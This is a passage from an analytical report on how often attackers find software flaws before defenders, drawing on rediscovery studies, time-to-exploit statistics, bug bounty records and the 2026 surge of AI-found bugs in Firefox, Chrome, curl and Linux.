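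The samples probably explain much of this gap, because the rediscovery rate depends on which flaws are counted, even when the program and the searchers are the same. Suppose a program has 50 easy flaws and 50 hard ones, and two groups search it separately. Each group has a 30% chance of finding any given easy flaw and a 2% chance of finding any given hard one. The first group reports about 16 flaws, 15 of them easy, and the second group finds about 28% of those. If a third group stockpiles only hard flaws, the second group finds just 2% of that stockpile.

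Public records contain the flaws people chose to report, so they favour flaws that are easy to find. BUSBY kept flaws that were useful for attacks, and about 60% of them were in software whose source code is not public. Bugcrowd, which runs reward programmes for finding flaws, gave Herr and colleagues figures that fit this explanation. People rediscovered 16.9% of the most severe flaws in its data, compared with 28.1% and 25.8% of those in the next two grades of severity.

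Neither study measured how often two secret holders have the same flaw. Clary says rival intelligence agencies may search in different places, which would make their overlap smaller than BUSBY's overlap with the public. Ablon and Bogart say it could also be larger, because such groups may use similar methods. A rival can also steal an exploit instead of rediscovering the flaw, as happened to the American National Security Agency before a group called the Shadow Brokers published some of its tools in 2016 and 2017. Herr and colleagues note that of five serious flaws in that leak, someone else had already found only one.

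### Attacks that nobody noticed

In *Before We Knew It*, Bilge and Dumitras (2012) took publicly known flaws and looked for attacks that had used them before they became public. According to *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks* (2013), a later summary of the work, they used antivirus signatures to identify the malicious files that exploited each flaw, then searched records from 11 million computers to find when those files had first appeared.

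The search found 18 flaws that attackers had used before disclosure. The attacks had gone on for 312 days on average, and Threatpost's *Zero-Day Attacks Thrive for Months Before Disclosure* gives the range as 19 days to 30 months. Nobody had previously known that 11 of the 18 flaws had been used in zero-day attacks.

The 312 days cannot be compared directly with BUSBY's 6.9 years. An attack may start long after someone finds the flaw. The method also misses flaws that stayed secret throughout the period and attacks that never reached the computers in the records. The table shows what each study measured.

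| Study | Starting point | End point | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablon and Bogart | A private group finds the flaw | An outsider makes it public | 6.9 years on average |
| Herr and colleagues | Someone reports the flaw to its maker | Someone else reports it before the fix is public | 12.7% of flaws |
| Bilge and Dumitras | A malicious file using the flaw first appears | The flaw becomes public | 312 days on average |

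The long attacks weaken Rescorla's case for leaving flaws unreported, because Rescorla assumed that people would notice secret attacks, which would usually limit the damage. None of the exploit developers Ablon and Bogart interviewed believed that a customer had exposed one of their flaws by using it, although the developers seldom knew how customers used them. However, Threatpost also reports that attacks increased about 100,000-fold once a flaw was public, so most attacks on a flaw can still come after disclosure, as Rescorla feared.

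### Whether old code runs out of flaws

Low rediscovery rates could mean that there are so many flaws that searchers seldom find the same one, or that the flaws are so hard to find that few people ever do. Fixing one flaw hardly limits an attacker if there are very many, but if there are few, each fix matters more and overseers could eventually find most of them.

*Milk or Wine* (Ozment and Schechter, 2006) tracked flaws in OpenBSD through 15 versions over seven and a half years. It separated flaws already in the code at the start from those added later. The old flaws made up 62% of all those reported. People reported fewer of them as time passed, which suggests that the supply was shrinking. It shrank slowly, since people took at least 2.6 years to report half of the old flaws they eventually found.

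A falling rate of discovery does not show how many flaws are left. The OpenBSD flaw that Mythos Preview found in 2026 dates from 1998, so it was in the code for nearly all of the period that Ozment and Schechter studied. People may have been running out of flaws they could find with the methods of the time, while harder ones remained. Reports could also fall if researchers moved on from old code to newer programs.

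### Equal skill without equal knowledge

BUSBY usually exploited a flaw within weeks of finding it, while outsiders typically took years to find the same flaw. The outsiders included skilled professionals, and nothing suggests they lacked the ability to find most of these flaws. They eventually found 75 of them. For those 75, at least, the delay probably had more to do with where people searched and which methods they used than with how capable they were.

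The inequality in the first section assumes that each side searches as soon as it can. If the overseer finds a flaw later than an equally capable attacker would, the extra search time counts against the overseer just as a lag does:

**window > overseer's lag + extra search time + repair time**

Suppose the window is one month, the overseer has no lag, and a repair takes two weeks. The overseer succeeds if it finds the flaw as soon as it can, but fails if it takes five years to look in the right place. A better model would help only if it also led the overseer to search more of the code.

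BUSBY's record cannot show how often defenders lose in this way, because the stock excludes any flaw that a software maker found and fixed before BUSBY looked. The record shows how long an attacker's advantage lasts once the attacker has it. It also shows that defenders can be as skilled as attackers in general and still be unaware of a particular flaw for years.

### When several people find the same flaw at once

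Some flaws stay undiscovered for a long time and are then found several times in quick succession. Herr and colleagues describe Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL that exposed data on a large part of the web. It went unnoticed for a little over two years, until Neel Mehta of Google and the Finnish security company Codenomicon found it independently within days of each other in 2014.

Spectre and Meltdown were two new kinds of flaw in computer processors. To save time, a processor guesses which instructions come next and starts on them early. If the guess is wrong, it discards the results, but the work can leave traces that let a program learn data it should not be able to read. Many processors had worked this way since the 1990s. In 2017 three teams, at Google, Graz University of Technology and the German company Cyberus Technology, independently discovered Meltdown. Jann Horn of Google and a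 group around the cryptographer Paul Kocher independently discovered Spectre. The flaws became public in January 2018.

The teams drew on the same earlier research into how processors leak information; they had not all become more skilled in the same year. In July 2017, another researcher, Anders Fogh, had also published an unsuccessful attempt at a similar attack. Once people understood that discarded work could leak secrets, experts knew what to look for in processors that had been on sale for years. A flaw's detection threshold therefore depends on what searchers know as well as on their general ability, so a new idea can lower the threshold for everyone who hears of it.

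How long a flaw has stayed secret is a poor guide to how long it will remain so. A flaw that has lasted ten years may last another ten, or several people may find it next month because someone has published a new method. Attackers can use that method too. Researchers presented Spectre and Meltdown with working attacks, so there was hardly any time between detecting the flaws and being able to exploit them.

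### Whether AI makes searchers find the same flaws

If everyone uses the same few AI models, private stocks of flaws could lose their value quickly. Filippo Valsorda, who used to lead the Go programming language's security team, argues in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* (2026) that this has already happened. Maintainers used to need outside researchers' insight, and needed those researchers to keep quiet until a fix was ready. Now, he says, attackers can get the same results from their own models, so secrecy matters much less. He adds that attackers probably also struggle to tell which of a model's findings are real.

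Some recent cases support him. Calif and OpenAI reported the same root cause in PHP on the same day, although the flaw was more than a decade old. Stenberg (2026) writes in *High volume AI vulnerability reports* that AI has brought curl duplicate reports, among other problems, because several people run the same tools on it. In cryptography research, two groups used the same OpenAI model on one problem and submitted their papers three hours apart, according to Scientific American's *Two research efforts gave AI the same open problem*. However, coincidences like these attract attention, and nobody hears about the flaws that only one searcher has found.

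*AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* (Mitchell, 2026) reports the best counter-evidence, a test by the security company Echo. Echo had Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and the downloadable GLM-5.3 search the same three open-source projects with the same procedure. After Echo removed repeated reports and false positives, 121 potential issues remained. Only 1 was found by all three models, 20 were found by two, and 100 were found by just one.

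The headline result of 1 in 121 makes the models look more different than they are, because it counts only the issues that all three found. An overseer would want to know how often its own model finds what the attacker's model finds. The three models made 143 finds in total, an average of about 48 per model. Each pair had about 8 issues in common on average, so a given model found about 16% of what another had found.

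That is roughly what chance would produce. Suppose the projects contain about 296 issues and each model finds any one of them with a 16% chance, independently of the other models:

| Number of models that found the issue | Expected by chance | Found by Echo |
|---|---|---|
| One | 101 | 100 |
| Two | 19 | 20 |
| Three | 1 | 1 |

The fit is less impressive than it looks, because the calculation takes both the 296 and the 16% from Echo's own results. It also treats the models as equally good, although Mythos found the most issues overall. If some issues are much easier to find than others, the true total is probably higher than 296. Still, models with similar strengths could overlap this little, because each may have found a small and largely random part of the issues. Running the same model several times would show how much of the difference is due to chance.

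*AI AppSec tools agree on just 5% of security findings* (Markovic, 2026) reports similarly low agreement among AI tools that check applications for security flaws. Agreement between tools is hard to interpret unless someone has verified the findings, because different tools may raise different false alarms.

Valsorda and Echo could both be right, because people may often find the same flaw when they run the same model on the same code, but seldom when they run different models. An overseer could therefore find more flaws by running several models. In Echo's test, three models together found about 41% of the estimated 296 issues, while one model alone found about 16%. An attacker who used a fourth model or searched for longer might still find many of the rest.

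Overlap should also grow as models improve, even if they keep finding flaws independently. On these projects, Echo's models were still in the early phase described in the second section, when better tools can increase the number of flaws that only the attacker has found.

More searching should also shorten the life of secret flaws. If outsiders found flaws five times as fast, the average life would fall from 6.9 years to about 1.4, under Ablon and Bogart's assumption of a constant yearly risk. An attacker who needed 22 days to build an exploit would still have more than a year to use it.

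Public bug records could show whether a second party now finds the same flaw more often. Researchers could repeat the study by Herr and colleagues on reports from before and after AI models became good at searching code, and count how often a second party reports a flaw in each week before it is fixed. They would have to allow for the larger number of people now searching, and record which model each finder used. If duplicates have increased mainly among people who use the same model, an attacker who uses a different one could still find flaws that stay secret.

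## How soon attacks begin once a flaw is public

Outsiders cannot see the flaws an attacker keeps secret, but once a flaw is public, security companies can look for attacks that use it and try to date the first one. Their best-known measure is time-to-exploit, the number of days from the release of a fix to the first known attack. It is negative if the attack came first. Time-to-exploit is about zero for the WordPress flaw described earlier, about −4 for PHP2Shell and about −64 for the cPanel flaw.

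### Starting and stopping the clock

Companies measure the time to the first attack from different starting points. Mandiant, a Google subsidiary that investigates break-ins, counts from the day the fix comes out. VulnCheck, which sells data on vulnerabilities, counts from the day the flaw's CVE (its entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities) appears, which can be much later than the disclosure. *Zero Day Clock* (Jericho, 2026) gives the example of a flaw in the mail program Sendmail that became public in 1983 and has a CVE number from 1999. When the count starts at the CVE, an attack that came after the disclosure but before the CVE seems to have happened before anyone knew of the flaw.

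The delay between a flaw becoming public and its first attack is measured to the first attack that somebody noticed and dated, so the real first attack may have come earlier. According to CPO Magazine's *Mandiant*, many first attacks have no public date, or one that gives only the month or quarter. Some measures instead run until an exploit becomes available, whether or not anyone has used it. Jericho found both definitions on one website, which reported that the delay fell from 2.3 years to 1.6 days in eight years. He objects that hardly anyone was tracking attacks systematically in the early years. He works on a competing commercial database, but anyone can check his point about the two definitions.

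### Mandiant's falling average

People quote Mandiant's series most often. The table combines figures from SoS-VO's *Time-To-Exploit* and two Help Net Security articles, *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines* and *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. The zero-day shares come from Cybersecurity Dive and, for 2018–19, from Metrick, Semrau and Sadayappan's *Think Fast* (2020).

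| Period | Mean time-to-exploit | Flaws studied | Share exploited as zero-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018–19 | 63 days | 60 | 58% |
| 2020 to early 2021 | 44 days | — | — |
| 2021–22 | 32 days | 246 | 62% |
| 2023 | 5 days | 138 | 70% |
| 2024 | −1 day | — | — |
| 2025 | −7 days (estimate) | — | — |

Attackers had exploited 58% of the 2018–19 flaws before a fix existed, so the median time from fix to first attack was already below zero. A minority of very late attacks kept the mean at about two months. Its later fall to a week before the fix therefore doesn't show that attackers typically used to need two months. Metrick and colleagues mention two flaws, with catalogue numbers from 2010 and 2012, that attackers were first seen exploiting in 2019. If the fix for one of them was nine years old by then, that flaw alone would add about 55 days to the average of 60 flaws.

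The 2018–19 analysis included flaws of any age that attackers exploited in that period. The 2023 analysis covered only flaws disclosed in 2023 and was published by October 2024, so it could not include delays of two years or more. If Mandiant calculated the 63 days from the 60 flaws in the 2018–19 analysis, part of the fall to 5 days comes from the choice of flaws rather than from faster attackers.

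The zero-day share also rose, from 58% to 70%, which lowers the mean even if attackers take as long as before to exploit each kind of flaw. According to SC Media, Mandiant attributed the recent rise to both more zero-day attacks and better detection of them.

### What a negative average means

In *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), Mandiant takes the average of −7 days to mean that exploitation routinely begins before a fix is out. Mandiant's zero-day shares support that, but the average alone could not establish it. Suppose attackers exploit nine flaws 5 days after their fixes and a tenth flaw 115 days before its fix. The average is −7 days, even though nine of the ten attacks came after the fix.

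The average time-to-exploit can also fall without any attacker getting faster. If a software maker takes 20 days longer to fix a flaw that is already under attack, that flaw's time-to-exploit drops by 20 days. The same happens if an investigator finds a trace of the attack 20 days older than the earliest one known.

When an attack precedes the fix, the overseer has failed to get the flaw fixed in time, but the timing does not show why. The overseer may have been unable to detect the flaw, may have been looking elsewhere, or may have heard of the flaw and not finished the repair, as apparently happened with cPanel. The average time-to-exploit also leaves out the overseers' successes, because a flaw that the software's maker fixed and nobody ever attacked has no time-to-exploit.

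### VulnCheck's larger sample

VulnCheck tracks many more flaws, including large numbers in WordPress add-ons and cameras. *State of Exploitation 2026* (Garrity, 2026) counts 884 flaws with first evidence of exploitation in 2025. Attackers had exploited 28.96% of them on or before the day the CVE was published, up from 23.6% in 2024, though Garrity describes the timing in the two years as highly consistent.

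The increase did not last. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) puts the share at 23.43% for the first half of 2026. Some of the 2025 increase may also come from record-keeping. VulnCheck itself published the CVEs for 81 of the 884 flaws, and when it did so because it had seen an attack, the attack necessarily came before the CVE.

Much of the gap between VulnCheck's 29% and Mandiant's 70% comes from old flaws. Only 47.7% of the 884 flaws VulnCheck counted, or about 422, had 2025 catalogue numbers. Most of the others had been public for some time, so a first attack in 2025 could only come after publication. The 29% amounts to 256 flaws. If all of those had 2025 numbers, attackers were first on 61% of the 2025 flaws, which is close to Mandiant's figure. The 61% and the 70% are both somewhat inflated, because recent flaws have had little time to attract late attacks.

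Other companies' results differ even more. TechRadar's *Forget zero-days* reports that the security company Flashpoint found an average of 44 days in 2025, down from 745, and that over 80% of the exploited flaws it had tracked in the past four years were n-days. Rapid7's figures for the third quarter of 2026 suggest much faster attacks. Pogorelec (2026) gives the main result in the title, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*, and Townsend (2026), in *High-Severity Flaws Exploited in Three Days as Ransomware Dominates Q3*, reports an average of three days or less for high-severity flaws. A trend within one company's data may be meaningful if the company has kept its method the same, but differences between companies' figures mostly reflect which flaws each company chose to include.

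### Counts of exploited zero-days

Google also counts the flaws that attackers exploited before a fix was public. It revises the totals as old attacks come to light.

| Year | Earlier count | Later count |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 69 | 106 |
| 2022 | 41 | — |
| 2023 | 97 | 100 |
| 2024 | 75 | 78 |
| 2025 | 90 | — |

The counts for 2021 and 2022 in the middle column are from Google (2023). The 106 is from Stone and Sadowski (2024), *A review of zero-day in-the-wild exploits in 2023*, the first review that Google's Threat Analysis Group and Mandiant produced together. The change from 69 to 106 is therefore probably due more to who was counting than to new discoveries. The first figure for 2024 is from SecurityWeek's *Google Tracked 75 Zero-Days in 2024*, and the latest figures for 2023 to 2025 are from Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026), *Look What You Made Us Patch*.

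The later counts show no steady rise. Attackers are known to have exploited fewer zero-days in 2025 than in 2021 or 2023, even though Mandiant's average fell from 32 days to −7 over that time. The counts also depend heavily on how a zero-day is defined. In Jericho's comparison for 2024, the website he criticises counted 320, his own database 89 and Google 78.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) combines zero-days and n-days in its 2026 figures. Greig reports its totals as 141 flaws disclosed and exploited from January to August, compared with 127 in all of 2025, which makes the monthly rate about two thirds higher. Google attributed the increase to rapid attacks using high-risk flaws, not to a flood of new zero-days.

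### The flaws that nobody attacked

All these figures start from flaws that attackers are known to have used. To find out how often attackers come first among all published flaws, one needs the total number published. VulnCheck (2026) puts it at more than 48,000 for 2025. With Garrity's figures, the calculation is:

- flaws first known to be exploited in 2025: 884
- exploited on or before the day of publication: 884 × 0.2896 = 256
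- share of all flaws published that year: 256 ÷ 48,000 = 0.53%

As far as anyone knows, attackers exploited about one in 190 published flaws before they were made public. Using Google's stricter count of 90 zero-days, the share is about one in 530.

The share was lower still in the first half of 2026. VulnCheck's 495 newly exploited flaws equalled 1.4% of the CVEs published in that period. Of the 495, 23.43% were exploited by publication day, which comes to 0.33% of all published flaws. The lower share is little evidence that defenders are doing better, because the number of CVEs rose by 45% from the previous half-year, while the number of newly exploited flaws rose by 10%. If AI models help people find thousands of minor flaws, the share will fall even if attackers do as much damage as before.

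VulnCheck says that attackers exploited barely 1% of the flaws disclosed in 2025, so most of the flaws had no known attacker. Many may have been useless for an attack or not worth the trouble. The 0.53% figure therefore also doesn't mean that overseers were faster than attackers in the other 99.47% of cases.

The count misses secret attacks. Bilge and Dumitras found 18 zero-days in old records, of which only 7 were already known to be zero-days, so the true number was at least 2.6 times the known one. Applying the same correction to 2025 raises the share from 0.53% to about 1.4%, and even a tenfold correction raises it to only about 5%. No correction of this kind covers flaws that attackers are still keeping secret, because those are not among the 48,000.

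More importantly, attackers choose which flaws to exploit. According to Help Net Security, the three flaws Mandiant saw exploited most often in its 2025 investigations were all zero-days, in business software from SAP, Oracle and Microsoft. VulnCheck reports that 56.4% of the 2025 flaws used in ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock or steal data and demand payment, first came to light through zero-day exploitation. Attackers may therefore find about half of the flaws that do serious harm before defenders do.

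The most useful denominator would be the number of flaws a capable attacker would have wanted to use, but nobody has a list of them. If that list contained 2,000 of the 48,000 flaws, including all 256 that attackers reached first, the share would be about 13%. A company deciding which updates are urgent can reasonably use the 0.53%, but an overseer who has to prevent one disastrous attack needs the share among dangerous flaws, which is certainly higher.

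### Whether AI caused the fall

Most of the fall in time-to-exploit happened too early for AI to explain it, though people often blame AI. Mandiant's average fell by 70 days between 2018–19 and 2025, with 58 days of that drop occurring by 2023 and 64 by 2024. As late as February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 could exploit almost none of the Firefox flaws it found. Kutscher also says that Mandiant does not consider 2025 the year in which breaches were the direct result of AI, and that human and systemic failures still caused the vast majority of successful intrusions.

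Charrier and colleagues describe other changes that could have made attacks start sooner. Spy groups linked to China seem to have become better at sharing exploits, so several groups now attack a flaw soon after its disclosure. Companies that sell surveillance tools to governments have also given more customers access to zero-days. In 2025, for the first time, Google attributed more zero-days to these companies than to traditional state spy groups.

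AI is a more plausible cause of the faster exploitation seen in 2026. Garrity reports that the median time from publication of a CVE to known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. Google found that attackers were getting better at using AI to turn fixes into attacks. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) reports that in November Google described a framework that exploited already-fixed flaws without human input.

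The fall in the median does not by itself show that attackers are working faster. With so many more new flaws available, they would exploit younger flaws on average even at the same speed. The number of flaws exploited within 31 days of publication stayed at roughly 200, close to Garrity's figures of 196 for 2024 and 194 for 2025. Townsend reports signs of AI in only 8% of the incidents that Rapid7 tracked in the third quarter, although attackers may use AI without leaving a trace.

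The share of flaws exploited by publication day fell in early 2026, but it should have risen if AI had mainly helped attackers find unknown flaws. The drop fits AI helping attackers build exploits for flaws others have found, which requires only the ability that arrives in month *B*. But this evidence is early, and attackers who found zero-days with AI in the spring may still be using them in secret.

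### Faster attackers or better detection

Better detection can make attackers look faster and raise the number of known zero-days, because it reveals attacks that people would once have missed. Charrier and colleagues explain that phone zero-days rose from 9 in 2024 to 15 in 2025 partly because researchers had recovered more complete sets of the flaws that attackers were combining. A falling count is also hard to interpret. Browsers accounted for less than 10% of the zero-days in 2025, which may mean that their defences are working or that attackers have learned to hide.

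Organisations seem to be noticing more intrusions themselves. Kutscher reports that they were the first to detect an intrusion into their own systems in 52% of Mandiant's 2025 investigations, up from 43% in 2024. Yet some attackers remained on network equipment for nearly 400 days, while organisations commonly keep logs for only 90, so investigators cannot use those logs to date the start of such attacks. If organisations kept their logs longer, investigators would find earlier first attacks, and the average time-to-exploit would fall even if attackers' behaviour stayed the same.

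To separate the two explanations, researchers would need a way of detecting attacks that stays the same from year to year. They could keep records from a fixed set of machines and search them two years after each fix for the first sign of an attack, much as Bilge and Dumitras did. Suppose that for flaws fixed in 2024, people at the time dated the first attacks to an average of 5 days before the fix, and the later search moved this to 40 days before. If people at the time dated the first attacks on flaws fixed in 2026 to 20 days before the fix and the later search still gave 40, detection would have improved and attackers would be no faster. If the later search gave 60, either attackers were starting earlier or makers were taking longer to release fixes. To tell which, researchers would need to know when each maker learned of the flaw, a date Bonhomme and Dulaunoy found in none of the open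 records.

The test is simpler for n-days. VulnCheck already runs deliberately vulnerable computers to see who attacks them. If it kept the number and type of these decoys constant, a shorter delay between a fix and the first attack on a decoy would be good evidence that attackers had become faster. Researchers would also have to follow every published flaw for the same length of time, whether or not anyone attacked it, and report zero-days and n-days separately.

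## Who finds flaws first, from bug bounties and exploit markets

Records of attacks cover only flaws that somebody caught an attacker using. Bug bounties and exploit sales leave records from an earlier stage, when someone has just found a flaw. In a bug bounty, a software maker pays outsiders to report flaws so that it can fix them. An exploit broker buys working attacks and resells them, mostly to governments, which want the flaws to stay secret.

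Neither bounty records nor brokers' price lists can directly show how often defenders find a flaw before attackers do. Bounty records show who reported a flaw and when, and often how serious it was, but not whether an attacker already had it. Brokers' price lists show roughly what an attack on a certain product is worth, without listing which flaws the brokers hold or how many.

### Bounties before AI

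In *An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs*, Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner (2013) examined three years of bounties for the Chrome and Firefox browsers. Google spent about $580,000 on 501 rewards for Chrome, or roughly $1,200 each. Mozilla spent about $570,000 on 190 rewards for Firefox, or $3,000 each. Flaws that earned rewards made up 28% of those listed as fixed in Chrome's security notices over that time and 24% of those in Firefox's. Each programme cost about $190,000 a year, which Finifter and colleagues considered good value compared with hiring full-time researchers.

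Outsiders therefore found about a quarter of the flaws. The makers' staff might have found some of these later, so the share they would never have found is probably smaller.

A later and much larger study, *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues, 2023), collected 25,358 valid reports on Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, and 6,066 on Firefox, up to September 2022. Outsiders sent 48% of the Chromium reports and 30% of the Firefox ones. Outsiders and insiders also tended to find different kinds of flaw. In Chromium, Google's staff most often reported code that reads or writes outside its block of memory, while outsiders most often reported code that uses memory the program has already released.

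Atefi and colleagues identified 37 Chromium flaws and 18 Firefox flaws that attackers had exploited. All 37 Chromium flaws affected the released browser, compared with 78.9% of outsiders' reports, and 71.4% were high-severity, compared with 45.3% of outsiders' reports. Outsiders seldom reported flaws in the part of Firefox that attackers exploited most often. These samples are small, and a browser maker may rate a flaw as more severe because someone has exploited it. Still, a bounty can bring in thousands of reports without covering the flaws that attackers most want.

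### Why more searchers find more flaws

*Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) studied 35 public bounty programmes on HackerOne, a website that runs them for many organisations. The number of rewarded finds in a programme grew in proportion to the number of researchers raised to the power 1.10, so a programme with twice as many researchers had about 2.14 times as many finds.

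Each researcher found only a limited number of flaws in any one programme. The chance of reaching a *k*th find fell as *k* to the power −1.85, while the total reward rose as *k* to the power 1.40. Their product, the expected payoff, falls as *k* to the power −0.45, so at the tenth find it is about a third of its value at the first. Researchers respond by moving to newer programmes. In the simplest version of Maillart and colleagues' model, each new programme launched in a month reduced the number of reports to every existing programme by about 1.2.

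Maillart and colleagues think this supports a 1999 theory that each searcher tests a program in slightly different conditions and so exposes flaws others would miss. People cannot easily change their skills and habits, so they stop finding new flaws while many remain for others to find.

Comparing programmes does not prove that adding people to one of them would have the same effect. Software with many flaws may attract more researchers because it pays well. The data also come from rewards, so people who searched and found nothing are probably missing. But the number of rewarded finds did not level off in the larger programmes, as it should have if most researchers had been finding the same flaws.

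### Duplicate reports

When someone reports a flaw already on the maker's list, the maker marks the report as a duplicate. Duplicates are the most direct evidence of how often different searchers find the same flaws. According to CERT/CC, an American centre that coordinates flaw reporting, Finifter and colleagues found that 15 of 668 Chrome flaws, or 2.25%, had multiple independent discoverers. Atefi and colleagues cite an average of 4.6% from the same study, so the two figures probably use different ways of counting.

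In their own data, Atefi and colleagues separated flaws in the released browsers from flaws in the development versions, which mostly testers use.

| | Flaws rediscovered | Outside reporters | Average days to a fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chromium, released | 8.63% | 1,297 | 81 |
| Chromium, development | 4.26% | 198 | 12 |
| Firefox, released | 9.27% | 413 | 74 |
| Firefox, development | 12.37% | 285 | 103 |

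Atefi and colleagues conclude that flaws are easier to find in Chromium's development version than in its released one, even though people rediscovered the development version's flaws half as often. Fewer than a sixth as many outsiders were reporting those flaws, and Google fixed them in 12 days instead of 81, which left less time for anyone to rediscover them.

Adding searchers raises the share of discovered flaws that more than one searcher finds, even if they all work independently and are no more alike than before. Suppose each searcher has a 10% chance of finding any given flaw. With 3 searchers, about 10% of discovered flaws will have more than one finder. With 10 searchers, about 41% will.

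Second reports also tend to come soon after the first. Atefi and colleagues estimate from a fitted curve that an unfixed flaw in released Chromium has about a 2% chance of being reported again in the first week and a 0.4% chance in the thirteenth. They infer that several people quickly find the same limited pool of easy flaws, while other flaws may stay hidden for a long time.

Since AI models became good at searching code, maintainers say they have received many more duplicate reports of security flaws. Willy Tarreau, who helps maintain the Linux kernel, said its security list went from 2 or 3 reports a week about two years earlier to 5 to 10 a day in early 2026 (quoted in Willison, 2026). He said most of the new reports were correct and that the list received duplicates every day, which had never happened before. The developers of Samba, a program for sharing files between computers, receive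 more than one report for perhaps a third of valid security flaws, according to *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Bagnall, 2026).

The Linux kernel project has changed its rules as a result. Its documentation page *Security bugs* tells people to treat any flaw they found with AI as already public, because several researchers tend to find such flaws at the same time, often on the same day. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, called handling them on a private list a waste of time, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports have made the Linux security mailing*.

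Not everyone sees so much overlap. A contributor to a security mailing list archived by Openwall (2026) had sent about a dozen AI-assisted reports to one major project, and none had yet been called a duplicate. If people reported a third of that project's flaws twice and the rest once, a quarter of all reports would be duplicates, and the chance of seeing none in twelve reports would be about 3%. Either that project has less overlap than Samba or its maintainers had not finished checking.

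The kernel was receiving roughly twenty times as many reports as before, which alone would produce many more duplicates, so the rise in duplicates does not prove that AI makes searchers more alike. Reports of the same old flaw on the same day are harder to explain by volume, and suggest that people were running similar tools on the same code. Bagnall also noticed that each invalid report was wrong in a different way. If that holds elsewhere, a second independent report is good evidence that a flaw is real.

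### The count for Firefox 150

Mozilla tried reviewing code with AI as early as GPT-4, but false positives made the results impractical to use. According to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, this changed once models could write and run a test for each suspected flaw. Mozilla fixed 20 to 30 security bugs in Firefox in a typical month of 2025. It fixed 60 to 70 a month in February and March 2026, and 423 in April:

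| How Mozilla learned of the bug | Bugs fixed in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, fixed in Firefox 150 | 271 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, fixed in other releases | about 37 |
| Other AI models | about 37 |
| Fuzzers and other methods | about 37 |
| Reports from outsiders | 41 |

Mozilla's public notices are consistent with the 271, although readers who looked for that number there found different ones. Mozilla groups many of the bugs it finds itself under a single CVE. Firefox 150 had three such groups, of 154, 55 and 107 bugs. Their total of 316 is higher than 271 because they include bugs that Mozilla found by other means. The notices also credited Anthropic directly with three CVEs, for flaws it had sent Mozilla a couple of months earlier.

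It is unknown how many of the 271 detected flaws an attacker could have exploited in practice. Mozilla rated 180 of them high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. A low rating can mean a crash that harms nobody, so some of the 11 may not be vulnerabilities. Mozilla usually bases a high rating on signs that the program has misused its memory. It seldom builds an exploit to check, because a failed attempt might lead it to dismiss a dangerous flaw and because it would rather spend the time finding more flaws. Many of the bugs would also be of little use to an attacker without another flaw to get past the sandbox.

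The jump in April also had more than one cause. Mozilla had built its own search system after Anthropic's first reports in February, and had already used the older Claude Opus 4.6 to find many flaws. By the time Mozilla received Mythos Preview, it could run many searches at once and pass the results straight to its engineers.

Outsiders were also finding more bugs. The 41 they found in April exceeded the total from all sources in a typical month of 2025, but made up only about 10% of the fixes. Mozilla's own search had become far more productive than theirs, but it had still not found every bug that outsiders could.

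### Chrome and 21 other organisations

Chrome had a similar surge. Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) reports 1,072 security fixes in versions 149 and 150, more than in the previous 23 versions combined. By March 2026, Google had received more bug reports that year than in all of 2025. It then changed its bounty to favour flaws that its own search was missing, and SecurityWeek reports that it also lowered the rewards. A later fall in outside reports would be weak evidence that Chrome had fewer flaws, since outsiders had less reason to look.

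Google could, however, use its records to estimate how much its own search misses. If outsiders report 100 real flaws in a month and 80 are already on Google's list, its search catches about 80% of what outsiders can find. It might catch a smaller share of what attackers can find, since they may search differently.

Epoch AI's count of serious flaws across 21 organisations was about 2.4 times its 2025 level in April 2026 and 3.6 times in May. Epoch AI expected the count to grow further because flaws take time to reach the public catalogue.

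Heavier spending, rather than the new model, may explain part of the rise. An organisation that spent five times as much and found 3.6 times as many flaws would have found fewer per dollar. A comparison with organisations that had the same budget but only older models would separate the two effects.

Counts of CVEs can also greatly understate a surge. The 316 bugs in Firefox 150's three groups would appear as three entries, and Mozilla notes that some browser makers create no CVEs for flaws they find themselves. This difference in counting may partly explain why Firefox's rise in April was roughly seventeenfold while the rise across the 21 organisations was 2.4-fold.

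### The end of curl's bounty

A bounty pays for reports, so it can attract people who have found nothing. During 2025 the maintainers of curl received more and more worthless reports written with AI, and they ended their bounty at the end of January 2026. They explained in a notice, quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, that rewards gave people too strong an incentive to make up problems.

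The worthless reports soon stopped, but the number of reports kept rising. In April, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, which was already more than double the rate in earlier years. About 15% to 16% of them described a confirmed vulnerability, slightly above the share before AI. If the share stayed about the same while the number of reports quadrupled, people were finding roughly four times as many real flaws as in 2024.

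Removing the reward may have driven away people who were only after money, but it can't explain the whole change. Maintainers of more than two dozen other projects told Stenberg they had seen the same trend, and Mozilla, which still pays bounties, describes a similar shift from worthless reports to good ones within a few months. Better models are the more likely common cause.

The volume of good reports created a different problem. In late October, curl was receiving about 10 new reports a day, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*. The maintainers then decided to discuss all flaws of low or medium severity in public. Stenberg (2026) says in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that over 90% of the reports in recent years had fallen below high severity. Public discussion lets more people help, but it also lets attackers see the less serious flaws before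 a fix exists.

The harm from this openness depends on whether attackers would have found the flaws anyway. Anthropic's scanner sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities in November, and Stenberg thought others would probably have found and reported them otherwise. In April he had warned that attackers using the same tools could find as many flaws before projects had time to fix them. Bug bounties and public trackers do not record the flaws those attackers find.

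### What exploit prices show

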